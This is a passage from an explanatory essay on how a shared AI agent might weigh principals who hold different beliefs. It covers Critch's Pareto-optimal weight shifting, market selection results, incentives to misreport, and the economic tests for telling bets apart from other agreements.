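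He concludes that state-dependent utility leaves part of the paradox in place and can't be relied on as the way out. Peitler and Schlag divide other authors' responses to his theorem into those that weaken the agent's rationality and those that weaken the Pareto principle. By that division, a Pareto-optimal policy belongs in the first group. Nakamura extended the impossibility in 2025 to people with less definite beliefs, but his planner ranks acts at a single time and has no observations to respond to.

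How much the loss matters depends on what the owners want from the agent. Mongin's insurer wants a single opinion to act on and would have to explain where that opinion came from. Alice and Bob may not mind that their robot has no view of its own about the cake, since each already has one. The robot's preferences between policies are still complete and transitive, and it keeps to its plans because it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, unlike the robot that kept averaging its owners' current beliefs with fixed weights.

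### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues built an agent of this kind and tested it in a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple environment where an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid. The agent always sees its position, but the grid may be slippery. If it is, each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it did not intend to reach.

The grid had two kinds of goal. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and was certain that moves never fail. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice was slippery. The researchers computed a policy in advance with a standard approximate method, using 331 possible ways to divide the weight between the two principals.

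In the first run, the ice was not slippery, and the agent began by heading for goal 2 in the top right corner. Principal 1 had given each successful move a probability of 1 and Principal 2 had given it 0.8, so each one multiplied the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1.25. After eight successful moves in a row, the ratio was about six times its starting value, and at the ninth frame the agent turned downwards and headed for goal 1.

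They then put the same agent on slippery ice, where its first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so his weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

Both runs match the theorem, but they demonstrate it only in one small grid, with beliefs that the researchers chose and gave to the agent directly. The main text does not state the starting weights, which affect how soon the agent turns. The second run shows the most abrupt change possible because Principal 1 was completely certain. If he had given a slip a 1% chance, one failed move would have cut his weight relative to Principal 2's by a factor of 20, and he could have regained some of it later.

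The researchers also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each point in a run, since someone who expects nothing more from a shared agent may want to stop cooperating. From each point, they simulated the rest of the run 100 times using the losing principal's own beliefs about the ice, and averaged the reward. On the non-slippery ice, Principal 2 still saw a good chance of reaching goal 2 until the ninth frame, because he believed that the agent was likely to slip soon and a single slip would have decided the outcome in his favour. His expectations fell sharply only when the agent turned. On the slippery ice, Principal 1 could tell after one move that the agent would never go to goal 1.

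## What the shift of weight does over time, and what it asks of the principals

The robot with the cake makes one observation and one choice. A shared agent that works for years would make thousands of observations, and the weights would shift whenever the principals' predictions differed.

Suppose the robot sees one coin toss a day. Alice gives heads a probability of 0.8 every time, Bob gives it 0.5, and their weights start equal. Each head multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each tail multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, in whatever order they came, the ratio is

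1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.9.

Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions. A head adds about 0.47 to the natural logarithm of the ratio, and a tail subtracts about 0.92. If the true probability of heads is 0.8, the logarithm rises on average by 0.8·0.47 − 0.2·0.92, or about 0.19, per toss. Over 50 tosses this comes to about 9.6, a ratio of roughly 15,000 to 1. The ratio still depends a good deal on luck. It reaches 15,000 to 1 if 40 of the 50 tosses land heads, but each head fewer divides it by four, so 37 heads would leave it at about 240 to 1.

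When one principal's probabilities are the true ones, the average change per observation equals the *relative entropy* of the truth with respect to the other principal's probabilities. This is the sum, over all possible observations, of the true probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the other principal's. The sum is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise, and it grows quickly as they become more different.

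| Alice's probability (the true one) | Bob's probability | Average change in the logarithm per observation | Observations until the ratio is about 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.76 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 57 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.0008 | 5,800 |

The weight can shift toward one principal even when neither is right. If Alice puts the probability of heads at 0.8 and Bob puts it at 0.5, the weight drifts toward Alice when the true probability is above about 0.66 and toward Bob when it is below. Alice could therefore end up with almost all the weight even if the true probability is 0.7 and she keeps saying 0.8.

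These speeds also assume that Bob never changes his mind about the coin. The theorem also covers a principal who is unsure of the coin's bias and learns about it from the tosses. If Bob starts out thinking every possible bias equally likely, Alice's advantage is only about 7 to 1 after 40 heads in 50 tosses, and about 70 to 1 after 4,000 heads in 5,000 tosses. He still loses weight to someone who knew the bias all along, but far more slowly than if he had insisted on 0.5.

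### Why both principals expect to gain

Alice expects the logarithm of the ratio to rise by 0.19 per toss on average, while Bob expects it to fall by 0.22, so each expects to gain weight relative to the other.

The effect is visible after one toss. If the coin lands heads, Alice has 0.8/1.3 of the total weight, or about 0.62, and if it lands tails she has 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. She expects a share of 0.55 after the toss by her own probabilities, and Bob also expects 0.55 by his. Their shares always add up to 1, but their expectations add up to 1.10 because they use different probabilities for the same toss.

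For given starting weights, the policy that shifts the weights maximises the weighted sum of what the two principals expect, but one of them may still expect less than under fixed weights. Suppose Alice starts with a weight of 0.85 in the cake example. A robot with fixed weights gives her the whole cake whatever its colour, which is worth 30 to her. A robot that shifts the weights splits a green cake, so she expects 29, while Bob's expectation rises from 0 to 18. To avoid that loss, she would have to bargain for a higher starting weight. According to Critch, Pareto optimality does guarantee that no further bet the policy could settle would appeal to both principals.

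Only observations change the weights. Suppose Alice is sure that the cake contains almonds and Bob is sure that it doesn't, and the robot has a camera but no way of testing for almonds. Their disagreement doesn't change the ratio of their weights. Nor does a disagreement about the cake's colour, if they both predict the same image. Alice may think that the cake is red and the camera accurate, while Bob thinks that the cake is green and the camera swaps the two colours. A principal can hold very strange views without losing weight, as long as he predicts the agent's observations as well as the others do.

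The owners may therefore want the robot to make an effort to check the cake's colour, even though neither cares about the colour itself. Each expects 7 more units of utility from betting on the colour than from splitting the cake, so each would give up to 7 units to have the robot check.

### The same shift in markets

Weight can move toward the better predictor without anyone designing a policy for it. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) traces this idea through decades of economics, including Paul Cootner's 1964 argument that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, so that their forecasts would count for more and more in the price. Much later, *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) proved that if traders are equally patient and choose how much to save, the market drives out those who predict inaccurately.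 *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proved that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only patience and beliefs determine who survives. Among equally patient traders, the worse predictor's consumption tends to zero.

The reasoning starts from the same weighted sum of expected utilities as Critch's theorem. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally patient and share a supply of one good. After a history h, the best division satisfies

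w₁·P₁(h)·(Alice's marginal utility) = w₂·P₂(h)·(Bob's marginal utility),

because otherwise moving a little of the good from one to the other would raise the sum. If Alice predicts better, P₁(h)/P₂(h) grows without limit, so Bob's marginal utility must grow without limit relative to hers. Hers cannot fall to zero, since the supply is limited and she can't consume more than all of it. Bob's marginal utility must therefore become arbitrarily large, which happens only if his consumption tends to zero.

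Competition leads to a Pareto-optimal allocation without a planner if markets are *complete*, meaning that people can trade a ticket on every event. Blume and Easley work through a simple case in which traders have logarithmic utility. The price of a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads is then the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. If Alice and Bob begin with equal wealth, the ticket costs 0.65. After one head, Alice owns 62% of the wealth and the price is 0.68. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, she owns 87% and the price is 0.76. Wealth moves exactly as the weights do in the robot's policy, and Blume and Easley conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner".

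The result depends on the traders being equally patient. For independent tosses like these, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, which is the logarithm of the discount factor minus the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the trader's beliefs. The discount factor is the value of a unit of utility next period relative to one now. Any trader whose index is below the highest disappears. Suppose Alice is right that heads has a probability of 0.8, but her discount factor is 0.80 and Bob's is 0.99. Her index is −0.22 and his is −0.20, so she disappears even though her beliefs are correct. A shared agent would also increasingly favor the more patient owner, because the less patient one values later outcomes less.

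If two traders are inaccurate to exactly the same degree and equally patient, neither wins permanently. Each repeatedly comes to own nearly everything, and prices keep swinging between their opinions. The analysis also assumes that the total supply stays within bounds. In an economy that grows or shrinks without limit, the shape of people's utility functions affects who survives.

Without complete markets, the better predictor's share of wealth can shrink toward zero. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, a woman and a man save by buying an asset that doubles their money every period. She knows this, but he believes it triples his money. His optimism makes him save more, so her share of their joint wealth falls from a half to less than 2% in ten periods. She can't profit from his mistake because nobody sells a ticket that pays only if he is wrong. Blume and Easley admit that the example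 is contrived, but it shows that people can profit from accurate beliefs only if the right tickets are for sale. A shared agent resembles a complete market in this respect if its policy can depend on everything it observes.

Someone unsure of the probabilities can also avoid the contest by not betting. According to Blume and Easley, Condie found that a trader who follows maxmin can survive alongside better-informed traders if the economy as a whole carries no risk, because he keeps a safe portfolio. If it carries risk and the true probabilities lie in the interior of his belief set, an expected-utility trader with correct beliefs drives him out.

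A principal who loses nearly all his weight may do better under a shared robot than a trader in the same position, because not everything the robot can do is scarce. As long as Bob's weight is above zero, the robot will still do whatever helps him without making Alice worse off.

### A disagreement that talking would not end

Bob has reason to accept this arrangement at the start only if, knowing what Alice thinks, he still believes he is the better predictor. Aumann's 1976 theorem implies that he and Alice must then have different priors. Suppose that Alice gives rain a probability of 0.9, that Bob gives it 0.1, and that both numbers are common knowledge. Let C be the set of states that their common knowledge leaves open. Alice may have learned any of several things privately, but in every state in C her probability of rain is 0.9. Her prior probability of rain given C is an average over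 what she might have learned, so it must also be 0.9. By the same reasoning, Bob's is 0.1, so they cannot have the same prior.

Critch and Russell call their assumption of common knowledge "critical", but they add in a footnote that a weaker condition would be enough: a persistent disagreement that the agent cannot mediate. They leave it to future work to help principals reach that point or to make the assumption unnecessary.

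The bet on the cake shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose Bob has secretly looked at the cake and will agree to the bet only if it is green. Alice thinks the bet is worth 27 to her, but whenever it goes ahead she gets nothing. If she knew he had looked, she could infer the colour from his willingness to bet and would refuse. A policy that shifts the weights would reward Bob for peeking.

Critch suggests that such principals might trade information for control. Alice could accept a lower starting weight if Bob told her what he had seen, since she could then ask for a policy that served her better. To arrange this, each could state how their beliefs would depend on the other's, and they could then look for a pair of beliefs consistent with both statements. Critch notes that several pairs may qualify, but does not say how to choose among them.

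How long would it take to talk a disagreement through? Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how many messages a person and a machine must exchange before their estimates of some quantity differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. If they share a prior, an earlier result by Scott Aaronson puts the number at no more than the order of 1/(δε²), however many states the world might be in. Nayebi drops the shared prior and obtains a bound of the order of

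D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states. A situation with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, and one with 30 has about a billion. Limited computing power and noisy messages make the process exponentially slower still.

Nayebi's bound does not apply directly to people who have good reason to keep different priors, because his parties want to agree and his protocol includes finding a shared prior. But it suggests that real principals will usually stop talking while each still has something to learn from the other. If an agent applied Critch's formula to the beliefs they hold at that moment, it would treat their difference of opinion as settled, though it may exist only because they haven't finished talking. Either of them might regret the policy after a few more messages.

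### Whether the principals will report honestly

The robot also has to find out what its owners believe, and if the weights depend on their reports, they may have reason to lie. Suppose Alice actually thinks the probability that the cake is red is 0.6, Bob thinks it is 0.1, and their weights start equal. The robot gives an owner the whole cake only if that owner's weight is more than twice the other's, and otherwise splits it. If Bob reports honestly, Alice's report has these effects.

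| Alice reports for red | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 18 | 27 |
| 0.6 (the truth) | All to Alice | All to Bob | 18 | 27 |
| 0.5 | All to Alice | Split | 26 | 18 |
| 0.1 | Split | Split | 20 | 20 |

If she tells the truth, a red cake makes the ratio of her weight to Bob's 6 to 1, far more than she needs. A green cake makes it 4 to 9, so Bob's weight is slightly more than twice hers and he gets everything. If she reports 0.5 instead, she loses some of her surplus weight when the cake is red, but the ratio for a green cake becomes 5 to 9, which is enough to get her half. Any report between 0.2 and 0.55 works as well, so she needs only a rough idea of what Bob will say. She gains by sounding less certain than she is, whereas the owners with belief sets had a reason to sound more certain.

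Bob can do the same. If Alice reports 0.5, he gains by reporting 0.3 instead of 0.1, because the robot then splits the cake whatever its colour and he gets 20 instead of 18. Alice also gets 20. Their false reports have now removed the bet, and Alice has a reason to change her report again.

Lying does Alice no harm here because nothing remains uncertain once the robot sees the cake. If the robot had to decide whether to plant her seedlings, it would use her reported probability of rain to judge what was good for her, and a false report could ruin the plants. Honesty is best even without such a risk in one special case, though a household with two owners is far from meeting its conditions. In that case, a great many owners share something finely divisible, and each has logarithmic utility. The robot divides it in proportion to their weights, and no single report has much effect on their total.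 An owner who reports r(s) for each state s, and whose true probabilities are p(s), gets an expected utility that rises with the sum of p(s)·ln r(s), which is highest when the report is true.

Critch lists this as an open problem, along with other ways to game the negotiation. To get a higher starting weight, for instance, Alice might overstate how well she could do without Bob. Critch thinks a machine should probably learn its principals' beliefs instead of asking them to write the beliefs down. But people who knew how the machine learned could change their behaviour to influence what it learned.

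*Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2020) examines whether a different rule for choosing an act, based on everyone's reported beliefs and values, could make honesty safe. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting either. The paper also requires the rule to choose the act that everyone considers best, whenever there is one. If every act is available, a rule that meets both conditions must in each state pick the favourite outcome of one of the people involved.

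The robot can therefore never split the cake, since half a cake is nobody's favourite outcome. It could always give Alice a red cake and Bob a green one. It could let Alice choose her colour and give Bob the other. Or it could start from a fixed assignment and swap the colours if both owners say they would prefer that. Bahel and Sprumont show that every strategyproof rule of this kind combines three types of assignment: those that ignore the reports, those that let one of two people decide, and those that need the consent of both.

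With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, these rules can produce the bet, which is what Alice and Bob want. With 0.6 and 0.4, the best outcome the rules can produce for both is still the bet, worth 18 to each, although splitting the cake would give each of them 20. So a robot that guarantees honest reporting can't compromise. Strategyproofness is a demanding standard because it requires that no owner can gain by lying, whatever the others report. Owners who know each other well might manage with a weaker one.

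### Staying after the bet is over

Suppose both owners reported honestly and the cake is red. The robot is about to give all of it to Alice. Bob agreed to this when he thought the cake was probably green, but now he would like to switch the robot off and argue for half.

If each owner can do that after losing, the winner gets only half a cake, and the bet is worth no more to either of them than splitting. If only Bob can, Alice gets half a red cake and none of a green one. She values that at 18, which is less than splitting is worth to her, so she would refuse the bet. Critch and Russell recognise the difficulty and say that future models should cover principals who keep some control over the agent.

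Over time, an owner's wish to leave depends on how he explains his losses. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, Alice's weight is 6.9 times Bob's. But if Bob is still certain that the coin is fair, he thinks he has been unlucky and expects the ratio to be even again after about nine more tosses. After 40 heads in 50, he expects to need 43 more. An owner who keeps his belief despite his losses may therefore stay for quite a while, as Principal 2 would have on the frozen lake, and leave only when too little time remains for the recovery he expects.

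The owners could build a robot that neither of them can alter or switch off. That would keep Bob to his word, but neither owner could correct the robot if it malfunctioned, which is a serious drawback. They could also each put down a deposit and forfeit it if they quit. That works only if someone they both trust holds the deposits, and if the deposits are large enough to outweigh what the loser stands to gain by leaving.

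### Minimum weights

Another remedy is to promise each principal a minimum share of the weight, whatever happens. Such a policy is generally not Pareto-optimal, so both principals would prefer some other policy at the start, each judging by their own beliefs.

How much the principals lose from a minimum weight depends on what the agent has to divide. In the cake example, with the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loser has a tenth of the weight after the robot sees the cake. Raising his share to a fifth, or to anything else below a third, makes no difference, because the winner's weight is still more than twice as large and the robot still gives her the whole cake. A minimum above a third cancels the bet, because the robot then always splits the cake, and each owner expects 20 instead of 27.

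It works better if the robot can cut the cake anywhere and each owner's utility is the logarithm of their share. The robot then divides the cake in proportion to the weights.

| Minimum weight | Winner's share | Loser's share | Certain share that each owner would consider just as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 72% |
| One fifth | 80% | 20% | 70% |
| One half (no bet) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

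A minimum weight of one fifth makes the bet only slightly less valuable to each owner here and doubles what the loser gets. If the loser could seize a fifth of the cake by leaving, the minimum would remove any reason to leave. When the robot can't divide the cake that finely, the owners would do better to guarantee each other a minimum outcome, such as one slice, than a minimum weight.

The owners of a long-lived agent also have to decide whether it should keep track of the ratio beyond the limit set by the minimum. Suppose that limit is 9 to 1 in either direction. The robot could track the full ratio but act as if it were never more than 9 to 1. After 40 heads in 50 tosses, Bob would then need nine tails in a row before the robot treated him any better. Alternatively, the robot could stop the ratio itself at 9 to 1. Bob's position would then improve with the next tail, but the order of the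 tosses would matter. Eight heads followed by two tails would leave the ratio at 1.4 to 1, whereas two tails followed by eight heads would leave it at 6.9 to 1, although the evidence about the coin is the same.

Alice and Bob may find it hard to agree on a minimum weight, because each expects to win nearly all the weight in the long run. Each therefore sees the minimum as a concession to the other, and would accept it mainly to keep the other from leaving.

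## Agreements that rest on a bet

Alice and Bob would both rather have the robot settle their bet on the cake than split it evenly, but only because they disagree about its colour. If both gave red the same probability p, Alice would expect 30p from the bet and Bob 30(1 − p), compared with 20 each from splitting. Alice would want the bet only if p were above 2/3, and Bob only if p were below 1/3, so no shared belief could lead both of them to choose it.

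An agent that rejected every agreement between people with different beliefs would turn down much ordinary insurance and investment. Economists have therefore looked for tests that separate bets from other deals between people who disagree.

### Two tests for a proposed change

Let g be the current arrangement and f the proposed one. A principal is *involved* in the change if f and g give him different utilities in at least one state. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa and colleagues say that f *no-betting-Pareto dominates* g if somebody is involved and

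- every involved principal prefers f to g by his own beliefs, and
- there is a single probability function p such that Eₚ[uᵢ(f)] > Eₚ[uᵢ(g)] for every involved principal i.

The belief p must be one that would make all of them want the change if they all held it, but nobody has to actually hold it. The cake bet fails because there is no such p.

*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) defines a stricter test, *unanimity Pareto dominance*. Every involved principal must again prefer f to g by his own beliefs, and must also expect every other involved principal to gain. If Eₖ is the expectation under principal k's beliefs, the test requires Eₖ[uᵢ(f)] > Eₖ[uᵢ(g)] for every principal k and every involved principal i.

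They present this as a standard of good faith. By Alice's beliefs, the cake bet raises her expected utility from 20 to 27 and lowers Bob's from 20 to 3. Bob believes the reverse, so each thinks they will gain 7 and the other will lose 17.

An insurance contract can pass both tests even though the parties disagree. *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs* (Crès and Tvede, 2018) describes two people, Cai and Djal, with logarithmic utility. Suppose Cai will have $2 if the oil price is high next year and $0.10 if it is low, while Djal will have the reverse. Cai gives a high price a probability of 2/3, and Djal gives it 1/3. They agree that Cai will pay Djal $1 if the price is high and Djal will pay Cai $1 if it is low. Both would want this contract if they shared any probability of a high price between about 0.22 and 0.78. Their actual beliefs both fall in that range, so each also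 expects the other to gain.

Gayer and colleagues use a start-up to show how the two tests differ. Ada needs $1 million from an investor, Babbage, who will get half the profit. If the company succeeds, it will be worth $10 million. Ada puts the probability of success at 0.9 and Babbage puts it at 0.3, but he expects to gain at any probability above about 0.18. Ada will have to work sixteen hours a day for three years. Suppose this is worth it to her only if success is at least as likely as failure. Babbage then wants the deal, even though his own estimate implies that Ada is making a mistake by accepting it.

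| Proposed change | Do all want it by their own beliefs? | No-betting test | Unanimity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake bet instead of an even split | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Cai and Djal's insurance | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Ada's start-up | Yes | Passes | Fails |

A deal that passes the unanimity test always passes the no-betting test too, because any one principal's belief can serve as the shared p.

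### What the no-betting test measures

Gilboa and colleagues proved that weighted averages of utilities can also be used to check for a shared belief. A suitable p exists if and only if, for every choice of non-negative weights on the involved principals, the weighted average of their utilities is higher under f than under g in at least one state. The cake bet fails this test with equal weights, because the even split gives the owners a higher total whatever the cake's colour.

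The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state and the other picks a principal. The second player then pays the first whatever that principal gains from the change in that state. A shared belief supports the change exactly when picking states with the probabilities it assigns guarantees the first player a positive average payment. By the minimax theorem, such a belief exists if and only if, for any probabilities the second player uses to pick principals, the average payment is positive in at least one state.

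This connects the test with the ex post position. A robot that weighted the owners equally would reject the cake bet by dominance, without assigning probabilities to the colours. The no-betting test does not require the owners to settle on weights first, because a change fails if, under at least one set of weights, it brings no gain in any state.

The test also does not use the principals' actual beliefs, apart from their willingness to accept the change, which is an advantage when they might misreport those beliefs. An agent that knows their utilities can run the test quickly by linear programming. The unanimity test, however, requires everyone's probabilities, so it reintroduces a reason to misreport.

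When outcomes are sums of money, Gilboa and colleagues define a bet as a deal that everyone involved wants, in which each person starts with an amount that does not depend on the state, and which adds no money in any state. If nobody likes risk for its own sake, no bet passes their test, because no shared belief would make everyone involved want it. Each person would want the deal only if it raised the amount of money they expected, and people who share a belief cannot all expect more when the total does not grow.

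However, the result depends on where the parties start. Cai and Djal would do better, by their own beliefs, to exchange $0.60 instead of $1. This would leave Cai with $1.40 if the price is high and $0.70 if it is low, and Djal with the reverse. The exchange passes the test from their original positions. If they had already insured each other fully, so that each had $1.05 in either case, they would still both prefer the $1.40 and $0.70 arrangement, but moving to it would be a bet and would fail the test.

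The owners of a shared agent would therefore have to agree on a default. The test blocks the bet if the robot's default is to split the cake, but leaves the bet in place if the default is to settle it, because both owners prefer the bet to splitting.

### Belief-neutral efficiency

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, over whether a pillow had a natural filling. Stiglitz thought the probability was 0.9, and Wilson thought it was 0.1. The loser would pay the winner $100. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would then have to buy a new one for $50. Each expected to gain $35, but together they would be $50 poorer whoever was right. Alice and Bob would be in a similar position if they gave something up to have the robot check the cake's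 colour.

Brunnermeier and colleagues treat every weighted average of the principals' beliefs as a reasonable belief. They then classify an arrangement f by what the agent could do instead.

- It is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under every reasonable belief, some feasible alternative gives at least one principal more expected utility and nobody less.
- It is *belief-neutral efficient* if there is no reasonable belief under which such an alternative exists.

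The alternative that is better than the bet can be different for each belief. Alice gives red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1, so the reasonable probabilities run from 0.1 to 0.9. If the probability is 0.5, splitting the cake is better for both owners than the bet. If it is 0.9, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. Both would then do better if the robot drew lots, with an 80% chance of giving Alice the whole cake and a 20% chance of splitting it, which would be worth 28 to Alice and 4 to Bob.

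The same method works whenever 0.5 ≤ p < 1. If the robot splits the cake evenly with probability 2(1 − p) and otherwise gives it all to Alice, she expects 10 + 20p and Bob expects 40(1 − p), each more than the owner expects from the bet. When 0 < p < 0.5, the robot can do the same with the owners' roles reversed. The bet is therefore belief-neutral inefficient. The even split is belief-neutral efficient because no other division gives the owners as high a total.

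Yet the bet is Pareto-optimal by the owners' own beliefs. The lots that beat it at p = 0.9 would be worth 28 to Alice but only 4 to Bob, who expects 27 from the bet. So an arrangement can be "inefficient" here even when there is no alternative that both owners prefer. This is the main difference from the no-betting and unanimity tests, under which one arrangement dominates another only if everyone involved prefers it.

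Brunnermeier and colleagues also give a version of their criterion for an agent that has already fixed its weights. One arrangement is worse than another if its expected weighted sum is lower under every reasonable belief. With equal weights, the cake bet is worse than the even split. If Alice's weight is three times Bob's, the bet's weighted sum is 90 if the cake is red and 30 if it is green, while the even split's is 80 either way. The bet is better if the probability of red is above 5/6 and worse if it is below, so the criterion does not rank the two.

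A modified version of the pillow story also produces no verdict. Suppose Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow would benefit society by $100. The bet then does good overall by Bob's beliefs but harm by Joe's.

### Which beliefs count as reasonable

The no-betting test allows any shared belief, even one that nobody would find plausible. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by arguing that when people disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and all of them might be. They acknowledge that allowing any belief creates a loophole.

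Suppose the robot's policy is also to buy a second cake if the first is blue, so that each owner gets a whole one. Both owners consider a blue cake impossible. But if they both gave blue a probability of 0.6, and red and green 0.2 each, the new policy would be worth 24 to each of them, while splitting would be worth only 20. The bet on red and green now passes the no-betting test because of a blue-cake clause that neither owner expects to matter.

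Restricting the shared belief to averages of the principals' actual beliefs would close the loophole, since every such average gives blue a probability of zero. The agent would then have to find out what the principals believe, and it could no longer allow for an error they all share. Alternatively, somebody could decide which states belong in the model. Either way, the agent needs a judgement about what is possible, and the principals might dispute it.

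The belief-neutral criterion also requires a judgement that some beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence. Brunnermeier and colleagues assume the planner is sure of this, and they exclude people who simply start from different priors. Alice and Bob may well be such people, because Critch and Russell assume that they have already taken each other's opinions into account.

### Chains and combinations of deals

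Two successive changes can each pass the no-betting test even though the combined change fails it. Gayer and colleagues prove this with the kind of example in which Alice is certain that an event will happen and Bob is certain that it won't.

| | Alice, if it happens | Alice, if not | Bob, if it happens | Bob, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one deal | 2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
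| After two deals | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |

Any shared probability between 1/3 and 2/5 would support the first deal, and any between 3/5 and 2/3 would support the second. But no shared probability would support both deals together, because Alice would need one above 1/2 and Bob one below 1/2. So the no-betting relation is not transitive, although it has no cycles. The unanimity relation is transitive because it uses the same list of beliefs for every comparison.

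How serious this problem is depends on what the agent can change. If it could choose each principal's utilities independently of the others', any change that they all wanted could pass as a series of approved steps, so the test would block none of these changes. But if the steps can only redistribute a fixed amount of money in each state, no series that starts from riskless incomes can add up to a bet. A robot that only divides a cake is also safe, since no step away from the even split could pass, but a robot that does many different jobs for its owners might not be.

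Crès and Tvede found a different problem when they considered a regulator who approves or forbids trades. They proposed three conditions.

- The regulator approves any trade that everyone involved wants if they all have the same beliefs.
- If several separate groups each have shared beliefs and an approved trade, the regulator also approves all those trades together.
- If the regulator approves two unrelated trades together, it also approves each one alone.

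They proved that the only regulator that meets all three conditions is one that approves every trade all the parties want. Adding two people, Ann and Bill, to the oil example shows why. Both are indifferent to risk and have $1 whatever happens. Ann agrees with Cai about the oil price, and Bill agrees with Djal. Ann can insure Cai, and Bill can insure Djal. The two people in each pair share the same beliefs, so the regulator approves each trade, and then both together. But all four would end up with the same money if Cai and Djal insured each other while Ann and Bill made a bet. If the regulator approves that combination, it must also approve the bet between Ann and Bill alone.

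The no-betting and unanimity tests both violate the second condition. They would reject the four-person arrangement because no shared belief could make both Ann and Bill want it, even though nobody in it needs to deal with anyone they disagree with. A regulator could avoid this awkward result by tracking who deals with whom, which would distinguish Ann taking over Cai's risk from Ann betting against Bill. This is harder for an agent with one policy for all its principals, because the policy specifies what each principal gets but not who supplies it.

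### When people have no wish to bet

Sometimes the principals disagree and still don't want to bet. Nakamura describes two results about markets in which the total to be shared is the same in every state. In 2000, Billot, Chateauneuf, Gilboa and Tallon showed that when each person's beliefs are a set of probability functions, an allocation in which each person's amount is the same in every state is Pareto-optimal if and only if at least one function belongs to everyone's set. Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki extended this in 2008 to people who find some probability functions more plausible than others. These people can reach a Pareto-optimal allocation without betting if and only if they share a most plausible function.

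Suppose Alice's probabilities of red run from 0.4 to 0.7 and Bob's from 0.3 to 0.6, and each accepts a bet only if they expect to gain under every probability in their range. Unless they enjoy risk, they won't bet with each other, because both ranges contain 0.5 and they cannot both expect to gain at that probability. If each instead has a single probability and the two differ, both will want to bet at least a little when the stake is finely divisible, because the risk of a tiny stake matters much less than the expected gain.

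These are the same conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences can follow the Pareto principle without ignoring anyone, though Nakamura notes that the proofs are unrelated. A shared agent is easiest to build for people who would not ask it to settle bets.

Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for agents who are not Bayesian, such as those with belief sets. Suppose Alice owns a ticket worth 1 unit of utility if the cake is red, and Bob owns one worth 1 unit if it is green. Both follow maxmin with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the probability of red, so each values their own ticket at 0.4. If they pool the tickets and share the winnings, each gets 0.5 for certain. This agreement fails the test because no single probability would make both gain from it, even though it removes their risk, which is the opposite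 of betting.

### Whether to forbid bets

Blume, Easley and three co-authors argued in 2014 for restricting financial markets, where traders with worse predictions can lose nearly everything. According to Crès and Tvede, the five found that limits on borrowing and on which assets people may trade, together with transaction taxes, could raise welfare substantially compared with complete markets. Gilboa and colleagues report that an earlier version of that work measured welfare by the outcome for the worst-off person under the least favourable of the beliefs considered. By that standard the even split is much better than the cake bet, which is worth only 3 to Alice by Bob's beliefs.

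Darrell Duffie objected to this whole line of work. According to Crès and Tvede, he argued that nobody has given a compelling reason to ban speculation between consenting people, or to treat beliefs differently from tastes. He added that behaviour alone cannot distinguish beliefs from tastes. An observer could not tell from Alice's bets whether she thinks red is likely or would simply enjoy a red cake more.

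Gilboa and colleagues reply that people do treat beliefs and tastes differently. We offer evidence to change someone's mind about the chance of a war, and we ask experts for probabilities, but we rarely argue that someone ought to prefer carrots to broccoli. This is a good reason to ask Alice and Bob to reconsider before they bet, but a weaker reason to stop them if they still want to bet afterwards.

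If the bet is forbidden, each owner expects 20 from the shared robot instead of 27. If each could expect 23 from a robot of their own, they would agree to share one only if it settled bets. The ban might also fail, because Alice and Bob could let the robot split the cake and agree privately that whoever guessed the colour wrong will hand over their half. They would then have to trust each other to keep the agreement, which they wouldn't need to do if a robot with a fixed policy settled the bet.

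The case for a ban is stronger when the people who agree to the bet are not the ones who would lose it. Gilboa and colleagues find the case especially compelling for institutions that manage other people's money. They suggest that a regulator could require a pension fund and an investment bank to show a single belief under which neither loses from their deal. They can imagine someone defending a person's right to bet on his own opinions, but not a pension fund's right to bet its members' savings on the fund's opinions. By this reasoning, a couple may bet their own cake, but two governments that share an AI system would need a better justification because they would be betting what belongs to their citizens.
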